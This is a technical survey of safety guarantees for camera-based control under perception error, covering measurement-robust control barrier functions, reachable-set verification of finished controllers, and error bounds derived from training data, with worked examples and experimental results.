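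The exact limit for this system is an error of about 0.58. Below it, for any estimate, some input is safe at every possible position. The theorem's formula allows an error of only about 0.08 because it combines worst cases. Its Lipschitz constants, which are 4 for the drift, 2 for α(h) and 2 for the gain, describe the steepest change anywhere in the safe set, and the condition adds the worst cases of the three terms as if they occurred together.

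### The Segway experiments

Dean and colleagues tested the MR-CBF filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within a safe region. In the first test they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle. The Segway left the safe region with the standard filter but stayed inside it with the MR-CBF filter.

In the second test, a virtual camera filmed the Segway from a fixed position at 15 images a second. A regression model, rather than a neural network, estimated the robot's position and pitch from the images. The researchers trained it on 800 images covering a grid of positions and angles, with deliberately noisy labels. They again set the error bound to 0.2. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe region with the standard filter but stayed inside it with the robust one.

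The largest error was 0.183 in the run with the standard filter and 0.201 in the run with the robust filter. The error in the robust run slightly exceeded the assumed bound, so the theorem does not cover that run, although the Segway stayed safe. One run with each filter also gives little information about how often larger errors would occur.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a real Segway with an onboard camera. The robot had to stay behind a line 2 m from its starting point, in front of a wall of boxes, while the operator drove it forward at 1 m/s. They compared the camera's position estimates with motion-capture measurements and chose an error bound of 0.4 m. They treated the speed, pitch and pitch rate from the wheel encoders and inertial sensor as accurate.

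The distance to the line can't be used as a barrier function by itself because motor torque changes the Segway's acceleration and has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks, so the gain is zero. Cosner and colleagues solved this with a backup controller that stops the robot and holds it upright. The software repeatedly predicts one second of motion under this controller. A state counts as safe if the robot would stay behind the line throughout that second and end in a small region where the backup controller can keep it indefinitely. The robust filter then applies the MR-CBF condition to these predictions.

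The filter ran on the robot's own computer 250 times a second. With a version that ignored perception error, the real robot crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed behind it. With the robust version, both the robot and its estimated position stayed behind the line.

### What the proof needs besides the bound

Dean and colleagues assume that a single measurement determines the whole state. This is often false for a camera, because one image does not show how fast the vehicle is moving and two stretches of road can look the same. On the real Segway, other sensors supplied the state information that the camera could not.

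The Lipschitz constants also have to be true upper limits. Dean and colleagues estimated them by taking the largest slope between neighbouring points on a grid. This slope can never exceed the true constant, so the method can make the safety margin too small but never too large. For the drifting object, the drift term F(x) = −2x² has a Lipschitz constant of 4 between −1 and 1, but a grid with a spacing of 0.5 gives only 3. Cosner and colleagues likewise estimated some of their constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the largest gradient. They leave better methods to future work.

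The proof also requires the filter to find a solution at every moment. To keep the solver from failing, engineers commonly add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the safety condition in exchange for a large penalty. The resulting controller always returns an input, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not necessarily enforce" the safety constraint. The safety theorem applies only to locally Lipschitz controllers, whose output does not jump when the estimate changes slightly. Dean and colleagues proved this property for the version with slack but left it open for the strict version, which therefore lacks a proof that it meets the theorem's assumptions.

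The theory also allows inputs of any size, which real motors cannot produce. When the gain is large enough, the proof of the third theorem uses an input as large as necessary, but the Segway's torque could not exceed 20 newton-metres. The gap vehicle has a similar limit because it cannot reverse, yet at a camera reading of 2.3 m the tightened condition requires a speed of −0.1 m/s.

In this case the lack of a reverse gear does no harm, since a stationary vehicle cannot shrink the gap. The condition requires reversing only because a reported gap of 2.3 m could mean a true gap of 1.8 m, which is impossible for a vehicle that has stayed safe so far. Nanayakkara and colleagues' 2026 paper removes this unnecessary requirement by considering only the possible true states inside the safe set.

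The proof also assumes continuous sensing and control, so the error bound has to cover the distance driven between images. At 4 m/s and 15 images a second, that distance is 27 cm, more than half of a 0.5 m bound.

### When the error exceeds the bound

The MR-CBF theorem gives no guarantee if the error is even slightly larger than assumed. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, designed a condition under which safety degrades gradually instead:

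F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁·‖G(x̂)‖ + γ₂·‖G(x̂)‖²

The engineer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂, and the error bound does not appear. The analysis treats a wrong estimate as a wrong input. Because of the perception error, the controller applies an input that differs by some d from the one it would have chosen at the true state. This changes dh/dt by at most ‖G‖·‖d‖. If ‖d‖ is at most γ₁, the margin covers the change and the system stays in the original safe set. If ‖d‖ is larger, the condition falls short by at most

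(‖d‖ − γ₁)² / (4γ₂)

and the system stays in a somewhat larger set, whose size follows from this number.

For the gap vehicle, γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.05 give the same rule as before, u = 0.5 × (estimate − 2.5). Suppose the camera overestimates the gap by 1 m, twice the assumed bound. The speed is then 0.5 m/s too high, the shortfall is at most 0.45, and the theory guarantees that the gap never falls below 1.1 m. The vehicle actually settles at 1.5 m, which violates the 2 m requirement but does not hit the obstacle.

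If inputs are unlimited, this condition has a solution whenever the ordinary barrier condition does, which is not true of the MR-CBF condition. In one simulation, Nanayakkara and colleagues started a system slightly outside its safe set. Beyond a certain level of error, the MR-CBF controller let the state grow without limit, while the new controller kept it bounded. The engineer still needs an error bound to know whether the original safety requirement holds or only a weaker one.

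Choosing γ₁ and γ₂ is also a compromise. In another simulation, a robot had to stay in a corridor while following a path that swung outside it. The ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor with errors as small as 0.1. With the same errors and γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following the path. Very large values can even reduce the tolerable error, because the controller reacts sharply to tiny changes in the estimate.

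### Avoiding states with no safe input

A filter can satisfy its condition at every step and still lead the system to a place where no input satisfies the condition. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) show this with a two-dimensional system that must stay outside an oval region, with errors of up to 0.5 in each coordinate. From several starting points, the system drifted into an area with no safe input. Crude Lipschitz constants did not cause the failure, because the filter they used finds a safe input for the exact set of possible states whenever one exists.

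In that area the sign of the gain is uncertain, as it was for the drifting object near the centre. The repair is a second barrier function,

h₂(x) = G(x) − c

where c is a small positive number. Keeping h₂ at or above zero keeps the gain positive, so that a large enough positive input always makes the system safer. The second barrier needs a solvable condition too. In this example its own gain is always 2, so its sign is never in doubt. If the gain of the second barrier could change sign, the designer would add a third barrier, and so on, which is why the method is called recursive. In the simulations with both barriers, a safe input always existed and the system stayed safe.

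This approach shrinks the permitted region, since the system may no longer enter states where the gain is close to zero. It also assumes a single input of unlimited size. With c = 0.1, the gain can be as low as 0.1, so correcting a shortfall of 1 in the original condition can take an input of 10.

The theorems do not cover every system either. A system that must stay outside an oval can keep to one side of it, but the drifting object must stay between two limits, and for systems of this kind the barriers may require contradictory inputs. Keeping the gain positive would mean keeping the object left of the centre. The original barrier then requires a push to the right large enough to keep the object away from −1, while the second barrier limits that push so that the object does not cross the centre.

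### Respecting the limits of real motors

van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, guarantee a safe input even when the motors have limits. Like the controller on the real Segway, theirs predicts what would happen if a backup controller took over. It then surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. The system may continue with its normal task only while the whole tube is safe and ends inside a region where the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. A feasible input always exists, because the system can switch to the backup controller, which the designers built to respect the motor limits.

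The width of the tube depends on how quickly a small error grows. In the general version of the bound, an initial error of δ can grow after τ seconds to

δ·e^(Lτ)

where L combines the Lipschitz constants of the equations of motion with the largest backup input. If L is 2 per second, an error of 10 cm becomes 74 cm after one second and 5.5 m after two. A longer prediction gives the backup controller more time to reach its safe region, but the tube may become too wide to fit inside the safe set. van Wijk and colleagues warn that this general bound may be impractical for some systems. For the gap vehicle L is zero, since its equation of motion does not depend on the gap, so the tube never widens. If the backup action is to stop, the vehicle is safe at any estimate of at least 2.5 m.

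The method also drops the assumption that one measurement reveals the whole state. Its estimator combines a prediction from the equations of motion with each new measurement, as a Kalman filter does, so it can estimate speed from successive positions. However, the designer needs a proven bound on the estimator's error over time and a backup controller that tolerates this error inside its safe region. The equations of motion must also be exact, because the analysis leaves out disturbances such as wind.

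### Correcting the observation instead of the action

The filters described so far all change the controller's output. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared this with changing its input. They simulated about 65 delivery drones on crossing and merging routes, with a learned policy telling each drone to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. An adversary distorted the drones' satellite-derived positions and speeds to make dangerous encounters look harmless. At the highest setting, the position errors reached up to 60 m in each coordinate.

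Both methods first computed the most dangerous traffic situation compatible with the reported data and an assumed error bound. The action filter replaced the policy's command if that command violated a barrier condition in that situation. The observation filter gave the policy that situation as if it were the real one and let it respond.

The action filter made almost no difference to safety. With the assumed bound at 70% of the maximum, the observation filter reduced the average number of times that two drones came within 100 m of each other from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode. Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the policy having learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, while the barrier condition covered only the next second. When the satellite data was accurate, however, the observation filter raised the number of close encounters from 0.02 to 0.08. With the assumed bound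 at 10% of the maximum, it lost most of its benefit when the real errors were much larger.

Zongo and Wei note that the action filter retains a formal safety guarantee, which the observation filter lacks because its effect depends on how the learned policy responds. Drones with the action filter still had close encounters, even though an action that satisfied the barrier condition was almost always available. One possible reason is that the filter's one-second prediction accounts for the drone's own change of speed but assumes that all other drones keep a constant speed. If the other drones also change speed, the real motion differs from the model behind the guarantee, even when every position error is within the bound.

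## Checking a finished controller by computing reachable states

A safety filter changes what the vehicle does while it is driving. Often the engineer has a finished controller instead, perhaps a trained neural network, and wants to know before the first drive whether it is safe as it stands. Reachable sets can answer this question. The perception error enters the calculation as a disturbance that can take any value in the error bound E at every step:

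next set = all values of dynamics( x, controller( x + e ) ), for x in the current set and e in E

The engineer repeats this calculation up to the end of the manoeuvre and checks that no set contains an unsafe state.

### The gap, one second at a time

Suppose the gap vehicle aims to stop at 2.5 m, reads its camera once a second, and has errors of at most 0.5 m either way. Then

next gap = x − 0.5 × (x + e − 2.5) = 0.5x + 1.25 − 0.5e

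The next gap is smallest when the current gap is smallest and is overestimated by 0.5 m, and largest when the current gap is largest and is underestimated by 0.5 m. If the vehicle starts 5 to 6 m away, the range of possible gaps shifts from [5, 6] to [3.5, 4.5], [2.75, 3.75] and [2.38, 3.38] over the first three steps, and it approaches [2, 3]. Each step halves the width of the previous range and adds 0.5 m from perception error, so the range stays 1 m wide. It never extends below 2 m, so the controller passes.

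The three computed sets prove safety for only three seconds. Proving safety for all time requires an invariant set. The interval [2, 6] is invariant because every gap in it leads to a gap in [2, 4.5], which lies inside [2, 6].

This vehicle only moves forward, so the gap cannot drop below 2 m and recover between two camera readings. If a vehicle can swing out and back within a step, the analysis must also enclose its motion between steps, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*.

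### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

Two numbers are enough to describe a range of gaps, but a car's reachable set has several dimensions and usually a curved shape, so tools store a simpler, larger set that contains it. The amount of extra space depends on the shape of the simpler set.

The simplest way to represent a set of states is with an interval for each quantity, which gives a box. Boxes need little computation, but they fit badly when the set rotates. Rotating a square by 45 degrees and drawing an upright box around it makes the box 1.41 times as wide as the square. If each step rotates the previous box, then after eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

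Intervals also don't record which values occur together. In the gap example, a program could first compute the range of speeds and then subtract it from the range of gaps. Gaps of 5 to 6 m allow speeds of 1 to 2 m/s, so the program gets a next gap of 3 to 5 m. The lower end combines the smallest gap with the highest speed, which the controller chooses only at the largest gap. One step later the range is 1.5 to 5 m, and the program reports a possible violation even though the vehicle is safe.

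A zonotope avoids this mistake. It is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. The starting gap is 5.5 + 0.5a, the first error is 0.5b, and the next gap is

4 + 0.25a − 0.25b

which gives exactly [3.5, 4.5]. The factor a stands for the same unknown starting gap throughout, so the computer can cancel terms. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes "concrete" analysis, which stores only a new range at each step, from "symbolic" analysis, which expresses later states in terms of the starting state and earlier disturbances. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) uses shared symbols in the same way to preserve the dependence between a neural controller and the vehicle it steers.

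Adding zonotopes and applying linear maps to them takes little computation. But zonotopes are convex, and Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) note in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* that nonlinear systems generally have non-convex reachable sets. Their polynomial zonotopes can describe curved shapes because they include products of the factors.

Taylor models also describe curved sets. Each consists of a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. The polynomial is most accurate at the centre of the set and can be useless near the edges of a wide set. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. A Taylor polynomial of degree 10 produces an enclosure 30 million times too wide, and higher degrees widen it further. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, produces one only 1.3 times too wide. The Taylor polynomial's inaccuracy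 on wide sets matters for vehicles that steer by camera because a generous bound on perception error widens the sets.

The closed loop determines whether small excesses accumulate. The gap rule halves differences at every step, so an excess of 1 cm added at each step never totals more than 2 cm. In a loop that enlarges differences by 10% per step, the same additions total more than 11 m after 50 steps. A tighter error bound helps from the first step, which is why Geng and colleagues calibrate separate bounds for different regions of the state space.

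### Working backwards with a value function

The reachable sets described so far are computed forward from the starting states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with backward reachable sets, which are computed from the unsafe states and contain every state that can lead to them. A backward set can therefore be used to check any starting state, whereas a forward set covers only the starting states it was computed from. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward sets to verify neural controllers.

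Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes backward sets from a value function. For each state, V is the smallest distance to the unsafe set during the time considered, assuming the worst possible disturbances. The state is safe if V is positive. In continuous time, the worst error for the gap vehicle is a constant overestimate of 0.5 m, and for gaps above 2 m the value over T seconds is

V(x) = (x − 2)·exp(−0.5T)

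From 5 m, the vehicle is therefore still 2 cm clear of the line after ten seconds.

For most systems no such formula exists, so a computer calculates V on a grid, backwards in time. This method handles general nonlinear dynamics and unsafe sets of any shape, and it doesn't have to enclose the reachable set in a stored shape at each step. Its only error is the numerical error of the grid. However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 101 points per dimension, three dimensions need about a million points and six need about a trillion. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) favors set propagation because, in its comparison, many such methods scale polynomially with the number of state variables. Neural networks can approximate V in higher dimensions, but the approximation must then be checked separately. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario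 Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) provides such a check with a probabilistic guarantee.

### Controller, observation function and estimator as one system

Standard Hamilton-Jacobi analysis assumes that the controller knows the true state and picks the best response to it. A camera-based controller cannot do that. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, get around the problem by fixing the controller in advance. Their framework, RoVer-CoRe, joins all the parts into one system:

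dx/dt = f( x, π( q( p(x), e ) ), d )

The observation function p turns the state into an image, the estimator q turns the image into an estimate with error e, the controller π turns the estimate into a command, and f describes the motion. The only outside inputs are the error e and physical disturbances d such as wind. The analysis lets an adversary choose both, and existing Hamilton-Jacobi software can handle this kind of problem.

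In practice, Lin and colleagues replace p and q with the true state plus a bounded error, so the guarantee still depends on the error bound.

At every grid point, the software needs the perception error that reduces V the most. It can find this error exactly for a simple steering formula. For a neural controller, a network verifier called α,β-CROWN computes a range containing every command the controller might give, and the analysis assumes the worst command in that range. This assumption can make safe states look unsafe, but it can't make unsafe states look safe.

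In the first case study, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from simulated wing-camera images. Lin and colleagues set the error bounds to cover a chosen share of the errors on test images and computed V for 20 seconds of taxiing. The computation took at most two seconds for each bound. The aircraft's starting state was provably safe for bounds covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors. The proof does not cover the remaining errors, about three in a thousand, so 99.68% is not a probability of safety.

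At 99.7% coverage, the original controller failed, but controllers with other steering gains passed. The analysis also produced the worst-case runs of unsafe controllers. One reacted so strongly to its estimated sideways position that it overcorrected and left the runway. Another relied too heavily on estimated heading and drifted off while its estimates showed it aligned with the centreline.

The second case study is a simulated lunar rover whose position error can grow by 10 cm per second in each coordinate while its headlights are off. Switching them on resets the error to zero but uses energy. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state and switched the lights on only when necessary. They also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid state. The estimates settled within the first tenth of the runs but missed many unsafe states, because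 random errors tend to cancel, while the worst-case error pushes the rover steadily in one direction.

A separate test compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a set-propagation tool, on the same neural controller and a single obstacle. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The test favoured RoVer-CoRe's grid because the rover has only three state variables and NNV enclosed its set in a new box at every step. Without these boxes, the ratio at one second fell from 2.4 to 2.0, but the calculation became intractable for longer horizons.

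### Planning a route through places where perception is accurate

RoVer-CoRe can compare finished controllers, but it leaves open how to find a route on which the camera works well. *VISION-SLS*, by Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, optimises the planned trajectory and the feedback around it together. "SLS" stands for system level synthesis, a method that optimises how strongly each disturbance and perception error affects later states and commands. From these responses the planner computes a tube around the trajectory and requires the whole tube to satisfy the constraints:

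planned value + largest effect of disturbances + largest effect of perception errors ≤ limit

The planner also penalizes larger tubes, so it may take a detour through states with smaller errors.

In one small navigation problem, for example, a robot must move from (0, 2) to (0, 0), and its perception error is at most 0.02·(p − 2)², where p is its horizontal position. This bound is 0.08 along the direct route and zero at p = 2. The planner sends the robot sideways towards the region where perception is accurate, and then to the goal.

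For camera images, a pre-trained vision network called DINOv2 extracts features, and a smaller network reduces them to a few numbers that depend almost linearly on the state. The error bound is a polynomial fitted to the remaining errors.

The simulations compared this joint design with a planner that assumes perfect perception and another that seeks information but has no safety margin. Each task had 750 runs. The table gives the share of runs that violated a constraint.

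| Task | Joint design | Perfect perception assumed | No safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small navigation problem | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car with overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Quadrotor with onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid backflip, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

In the car task, a visual obstruction covered the middle of a parking lot, and the joint design steered the car around it. In the humanoid task, the perception error was equally large everywhere, so seeking better views brought no advantage. That task instead tested how the method handles a large system. The robot has 59 state variables, and planning took more than three hours. A real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, crossed an office using its own camera. It stayed inside the computed tube in all three runs.

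The safety theorem requires the error bound to be valid, but the calibration supports this only empirically. Some outliers may lie above the fitted polynomial curve. In the parking lot, the fitted bound covered 91.4% of 500 test errors after calibration on 50 images and 99% after calibration on 500 or 1,500. Even with 99% coverage, errors could fall outside the bound during the car's 30 steps.

The implementation also omits the error from linearising the equations of motion, which the theorem requires the tube to include. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues justify this omission by the success of their tubes in the experiments. The violations in 1.6% of car runs mean that at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed in the experiment, so they do not contradict the theorem.

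### When to check and when to filter

A reachability check suits a finished controller when the engineer knows its starting states and task in advance. It needs a description of the unsafe states but no barrier function. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026), which extends the method to changing estimation uncertainty, stresses that barrier methods certify a user-supplied barrier, while reachability computes the states to avoid.

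Reachable sets can also prove that the vehicle makes progress. The range [2.38, 3.38] after three seconds shows that the gap vehicle comes within 3.4 m of the obstacle. A barrier condition alone cannot prove progress, because a vehicle that never moved would satisfy it.

A barrier-based filter is the better choice when obstacles appear only during the drive, when engineers keep retraining the controller, or when the controller is too large to analyse. The filter evaluates its condition only at the current estimate, regardless of how the proposed command was produced. An engineer can also combine the methods by checking the controller and its filter together as one finished controller. If the model includes motor limits and the time between images, this check covers their effects, which the basic MR-CBF theorem leaves out.

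### Reading a failed check

Xie and Alanwar's program returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN. PROVEN is reliable, but UNKNOWN "carries no information" because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe systems whose computed reachable sets are loose. The engineer has to find out which case applies.

Searching for an actual violation is a sensible first step. With the original rule, which aims to stop at 2 m, the range [5, 6] becomes [3.25, 4.25], [2.38, 3.38] and then [1.94, 2.94]. A simulation that starts at 5 m with a constant overestimate of 0.5 m also reaches 1.94 m at the third step, so the violation can occur under the assumed bound and the controller has to change. Akinwande and colleagues, who verify controllers through an image generator, also begin with such a search. They divide the starting states into cells and mark a whole cell unsafe if they find a violation in it, although some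 of its states may be safe.

If the search finds nothing, the sets may be too loose. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), which already includes measurement noise, splits the starting set into smaller pieces to tighten the result. Splitting does not always help, because the perception error adds new uncertainty at every step. The interval program that raised a false alarm for the gap vehicle still raises one after three steps when the vehicle starts at exactly 5 m. A zonotope avoids the false alarm because it preserves the relationship between gap and speed.

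A violation can also be genuine in the model but depend on errors that the real camera cannot make. If the engineer assumes errors of up to 1 m, the 2.5 m rule fails too, since a constant overestimate of 1 m brings the vehicle towards 1.5 m. The engineer can then test the camera at the gaps that occur in this run. If the evidence supports a bound of 0.5 m there, the check passes. However, only evidence about the camera can justify narrowing the bound. If an engineer chose 99.68% coverage for the taxiing aircraft because the proof fails at 99.7%, the proof would be valid only for errors within a bound that the camera's errors are known to exceed.

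## Error bounds from smoothness and dense training data

The simplest evidence about a camera is a list of its errors at known states. An engineer can park the gap vehicle at measured distances from the obstacle and compare each estimate with the true value. This gives the error at the tested distances, but the vehicle also drives through all the distances in between. To cover those, the engineer assumes that the error is smooth, so that it cannot change much over a short distance:

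error at x ≤ error at the nearest tested state + S × distance to that state

The number S limits how steeply the error can rise. Suppose the engineer tests every 50 cm, never finds an error above 0.2 m, and takes S to be 0.4. Every distance in the tested range is within 25 cm of a tested one, so the error is at most 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3 m.

### Keeping the vehicle near its training data

This bound becomes looser as the vehicle moves away from the tested states, and large errors can push it away. Dean and colleagues dealt with both effects together in 2019, for systems with known linear equations of motion. They combine two inequalities:

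largest error ≤ R + S × largest distance from the data

largest distance from the data ≤ D + K × largest error

R is the largest error on the training data, and D is how far the vehicle would stray from the data with perfect perception. K is the controller's sensitivity, the furthest that perception errors of size 1 can push the vehicle off course. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

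largest distance ≤ (D + K·R) / (1 − K·S)

largest error ≤ (R + S·D) / (1 − K·S)

The published formula for the error omits the S in front of D, but the version above follows from the two inequalities. The result requires K·S to be less than 1 and the largest distance to be at most r, the radius around each training state within which the slope limit holds.

For example, let R = 0.1 m, D = 0.2 m, S = 0.5 and r = 1 m. With K = 0.8, the vehicle stays within 0.47 m of its training data and the error stays below 0.34 m. With K = 1.6, the formula gives a distance of 1.8 m, which is outside the 1 m radius, so there is no guarantee.

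The same step-by-step induction that works for invariants keeps this argument from being circular.

Dean and colleagues add the limit on K to the controller design. A less sensitive controller follows its route less closely, so the design has to balance low sensitivity against accurate tracking. They also show that the limit cannot be loosened for one class of systems, because if K·S reaches 1, some error function with slope S makes the system unstable.

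They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a linear function estimated the position of a blurry white circle on a black background. In the second, a vehicle followed a fixed course in the driving simulator CARLA, using images from a dashboard camera. One estimator was a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images. The other used visual odometry, which matches features in a new image with those in about 200 reference images from known positions.

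Across 200 runs, controllers designed with the limit on K stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed. The published results are medians and quartiles, which give little information about the worst runs. The simulation also treated the vehicle as a point whose acceleration the controller set directly, which is much simpler than steering a car.

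### How many images a safety requirement demands

Dean and colleagues' 2020 paper on MR-CBFs uses a bound that depends on how many training images come from nearby states:

error ≤ L·γ + σ/√n

Here n is the number of training states within a distance γ of the current state. The formula comes from an estimator that finds similar training images and averages their recorded states. The first term accounts for the differences between those states and the current one. The second accounts for noise in the recorded states and shrinks as the estimator averages more of them. A larger γ includes more images, but from less similar states. The derivation applies to this averaging method and not to neural networks in general.

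Solving for n gives the number of images needed near each state:

n > σ² / (tolerable error − L·γ)²

The paper uses the largest error that an MR-CBF can tolerate. The contract for the gap vehicle gives simpler numbers. With the original rule and one reading per second, the vehicle can tolerate an overestimate of x − 2 metres at a gap of x metres. The table assumes L = 0.5, γ = 10 cm and σ = 1 m.

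| True gap | Tolerable overestimate | Images needed within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m | 1 |
| 3 m | 1 m | 2 |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 5 |
| 2.2 m | 0.2 m | 45 |
| 2.1 m | 0.1 m | 401 |
| 2.05 m | 0.05 m | no number is enough |

A smaller γ would help at 2.05 m, but at 2 m the tolerable error is zero and no amount of data is enough. If the vehicle aims to stop at 2.5 m, it can tolerate an overestimate of 0.5 m at the 2 m line, and five images are enough there. A modest margin in the controller can therefore greatly reduce the data needed.

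The number of state variables matters even more. Suppose each variable ranges over 4 m and every cell with 20 cm sides needs five images. Then one variable requires 100 images, three require 40,000 and six require 320 million.

The bound also holds with a chosen probability only for one fixed state at a time, while a moving vehicle passes through infinitely many. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht give an extreme example of the problem. Their estimator is perfect throughout a measured range except at a single position, where it returns zero. Random tests would almost certainly miss that position, and the average error is zero. But a route can take the system exactly there, causing the controller to apply the wrong correction. The system then reaches the edge of the range, and its state grows without limit.

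They therefore prove a bound that covers every state in a region at once. To collect the data, a second sensor, simple but noisy, guides the vehicle to positions spread evenly over the region and records where it is. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks in proportion to

1 / T^(1/(p+4))

where T is the number of images and p is the number of state variables that affect the image. Halving the bound takes 32 times as many images for one variable and 128 times as many for three.

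In their simulations, control failed where training data was sparse. A drone with a downward-facing camera, trained on circles with radii of 35 to 45 m, could follow an oval with half-widths of 38 and 40 m. On an oval with half-widths of 32 and 40 m, its errors grew until it left the training region and lost control. A simulated car failed even though its route lay inside the well-sampled area, because its images depended on heading as well as position and the training data did not cover headings densely.

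### Planning with a local bound

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) extends the approach to nonlinear systems and to states that a single image does not reveal. The network estimates only what an image shows, such as a car's position and heading. An observer combines these estimates with the equations of motion to estimate the car's speed. Chou et al. use data to estimate an error bound that holds with high probability in a "trusted domain" near the training states.

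Their controller uses contraction theory, which studies how quickly neighbouring trajectories approach each other. If the controller shrinks deviations at a rate λ and errors add at most w to the deviation per second, a vehicle that starts on its route never deviates by more than w/λ. With λ = 2 per second and w = 0.4 m/s, the bound is 20 cm. The planner uses these bounds to choose routes that the vehicle can follow safely within the trusted domain.

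In simulations, the method safely guided a car, a quadrotor and a robot arm to their goals, while planners that ignored the trusted domain or the estimation errors could be unsafe. The guarantee assumes known equations of motion and noise-free training images. It also depends on Lipschitz constants that Chou and colleagues estimate from data.

*Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues, 2025) builds a predictive controller on the same perception model. It assumes a fixed error bound near the operating point instead of deriving one from a slope. On a real wheeled robot in a 2 m by 2 m area, the controller had a total penalty of 9,020 for distance from the target and control effort, compared with 12,320 for a design that assumed Gaussian noise.

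The bound in this experiment was about 5 cm in one direction and 7 cm in the other. It covered 95% of the measured errors, but the theorem requires it to cover all of them. Niknejad and colleagues also simplified the perception task by reducing every overhead image to a white square on a black background, which removed most of the visual variation that makes perception difficult.

### Glare, occlusion and lost lane markings

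A low sun can make the error bound useless, even if the error is still technically smooth. As a car turns, sunlight may suddenly enter the lens and hide the lane markings. If the error rises by 1 m while the car moves 1 cm, S is at least 100, and tests every 50 cm give a bound of more than 25 m. Dean and colleagues' condition K·S < 1 would then require a controller that lets the car move less than 1 cm off course for every metre of perception error.

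Glare can also appear while the car stands still, because the sun's position is an environment parameter. Dean and colleagues note that many of their results extend to disturbances that change the estimate by a bounded amount, such as random pixel noise, brightness adjustments or small obstructions. For strong glare, the engineer would need separate evidence for that bound. Adding the sun's angle as a variable would require 20 times as many images if it were divided into 20 cells, like each variable in the earlier example.

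Occlusion causes similar problems. In Dean and Recht's simulations, even a method that kept adding new images to its map made large errors where a tall building blocked the drone's view, or where a wall and a statue blocked the car's. They found these places by testing on a grid, whose points were about 2 m apart for the drone, so a narrower obstruction could have fallen between two points.

The error can jump when a lane marking leaves the picture. If the software estimates the car's position from the nearest visible marking on the left, it may switch to the next marking when that one drops out of view. With lanes 4 m wide, the estimate then jumps by 4 m. No finite S describes this error, because the estimate skips all the values in between. More images can show where the jump occurs, but they cannot make the error smooth.

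Dean and colleagues acknowledge that visual odometry may also violate their smoothness assumption when feature matching fails. Their vehicle stayed safe anyway, and they suggest that the robust controller kept it away from such failures. This supports staying near the reference images, but the theorem would not cover a run in which matching failed.

### Why a sampled slope is not a proven limit

Even where the error is smooth, someone has to supply S. Dean and colleagues sample extra states around each training state and take the steepest slope they observe, Ŝ. The true limit may be higher, so they add a margin:

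S ≤ Ŝ·(1 + ε/τ) + L·ε/τ

Here every state is within ε of a sample, and the steepest slope occurs at least τ away from the training state. L is a Lipschitz constant of the error function near the training state. With Ŝ = 0.4, ε = 5 cm and τ = 50 cm, the limit is 0.54 for L = 1 and 1.44 for L = 10. The margin shrinks as the samples become denser, but computing it requires L, another smoothness constant that nobody has measured.

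Samples alone cannot bound the error between tested inputs. A camera that is perfect at every tested distance could still be wrong by a metre halfway between two of them. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the general point that, without sampling every possible input, one can construct a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant but not an upper one.

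Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers an estimate of the Lipschitz constant above the largest observed slope. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a procedure in which the engineer draws many pairs of data points, records the steepest slope among them, and repeats this to collect a set of maxima. The engineer then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper endpoint, to these maxima and uses that endpoint as the estimate.

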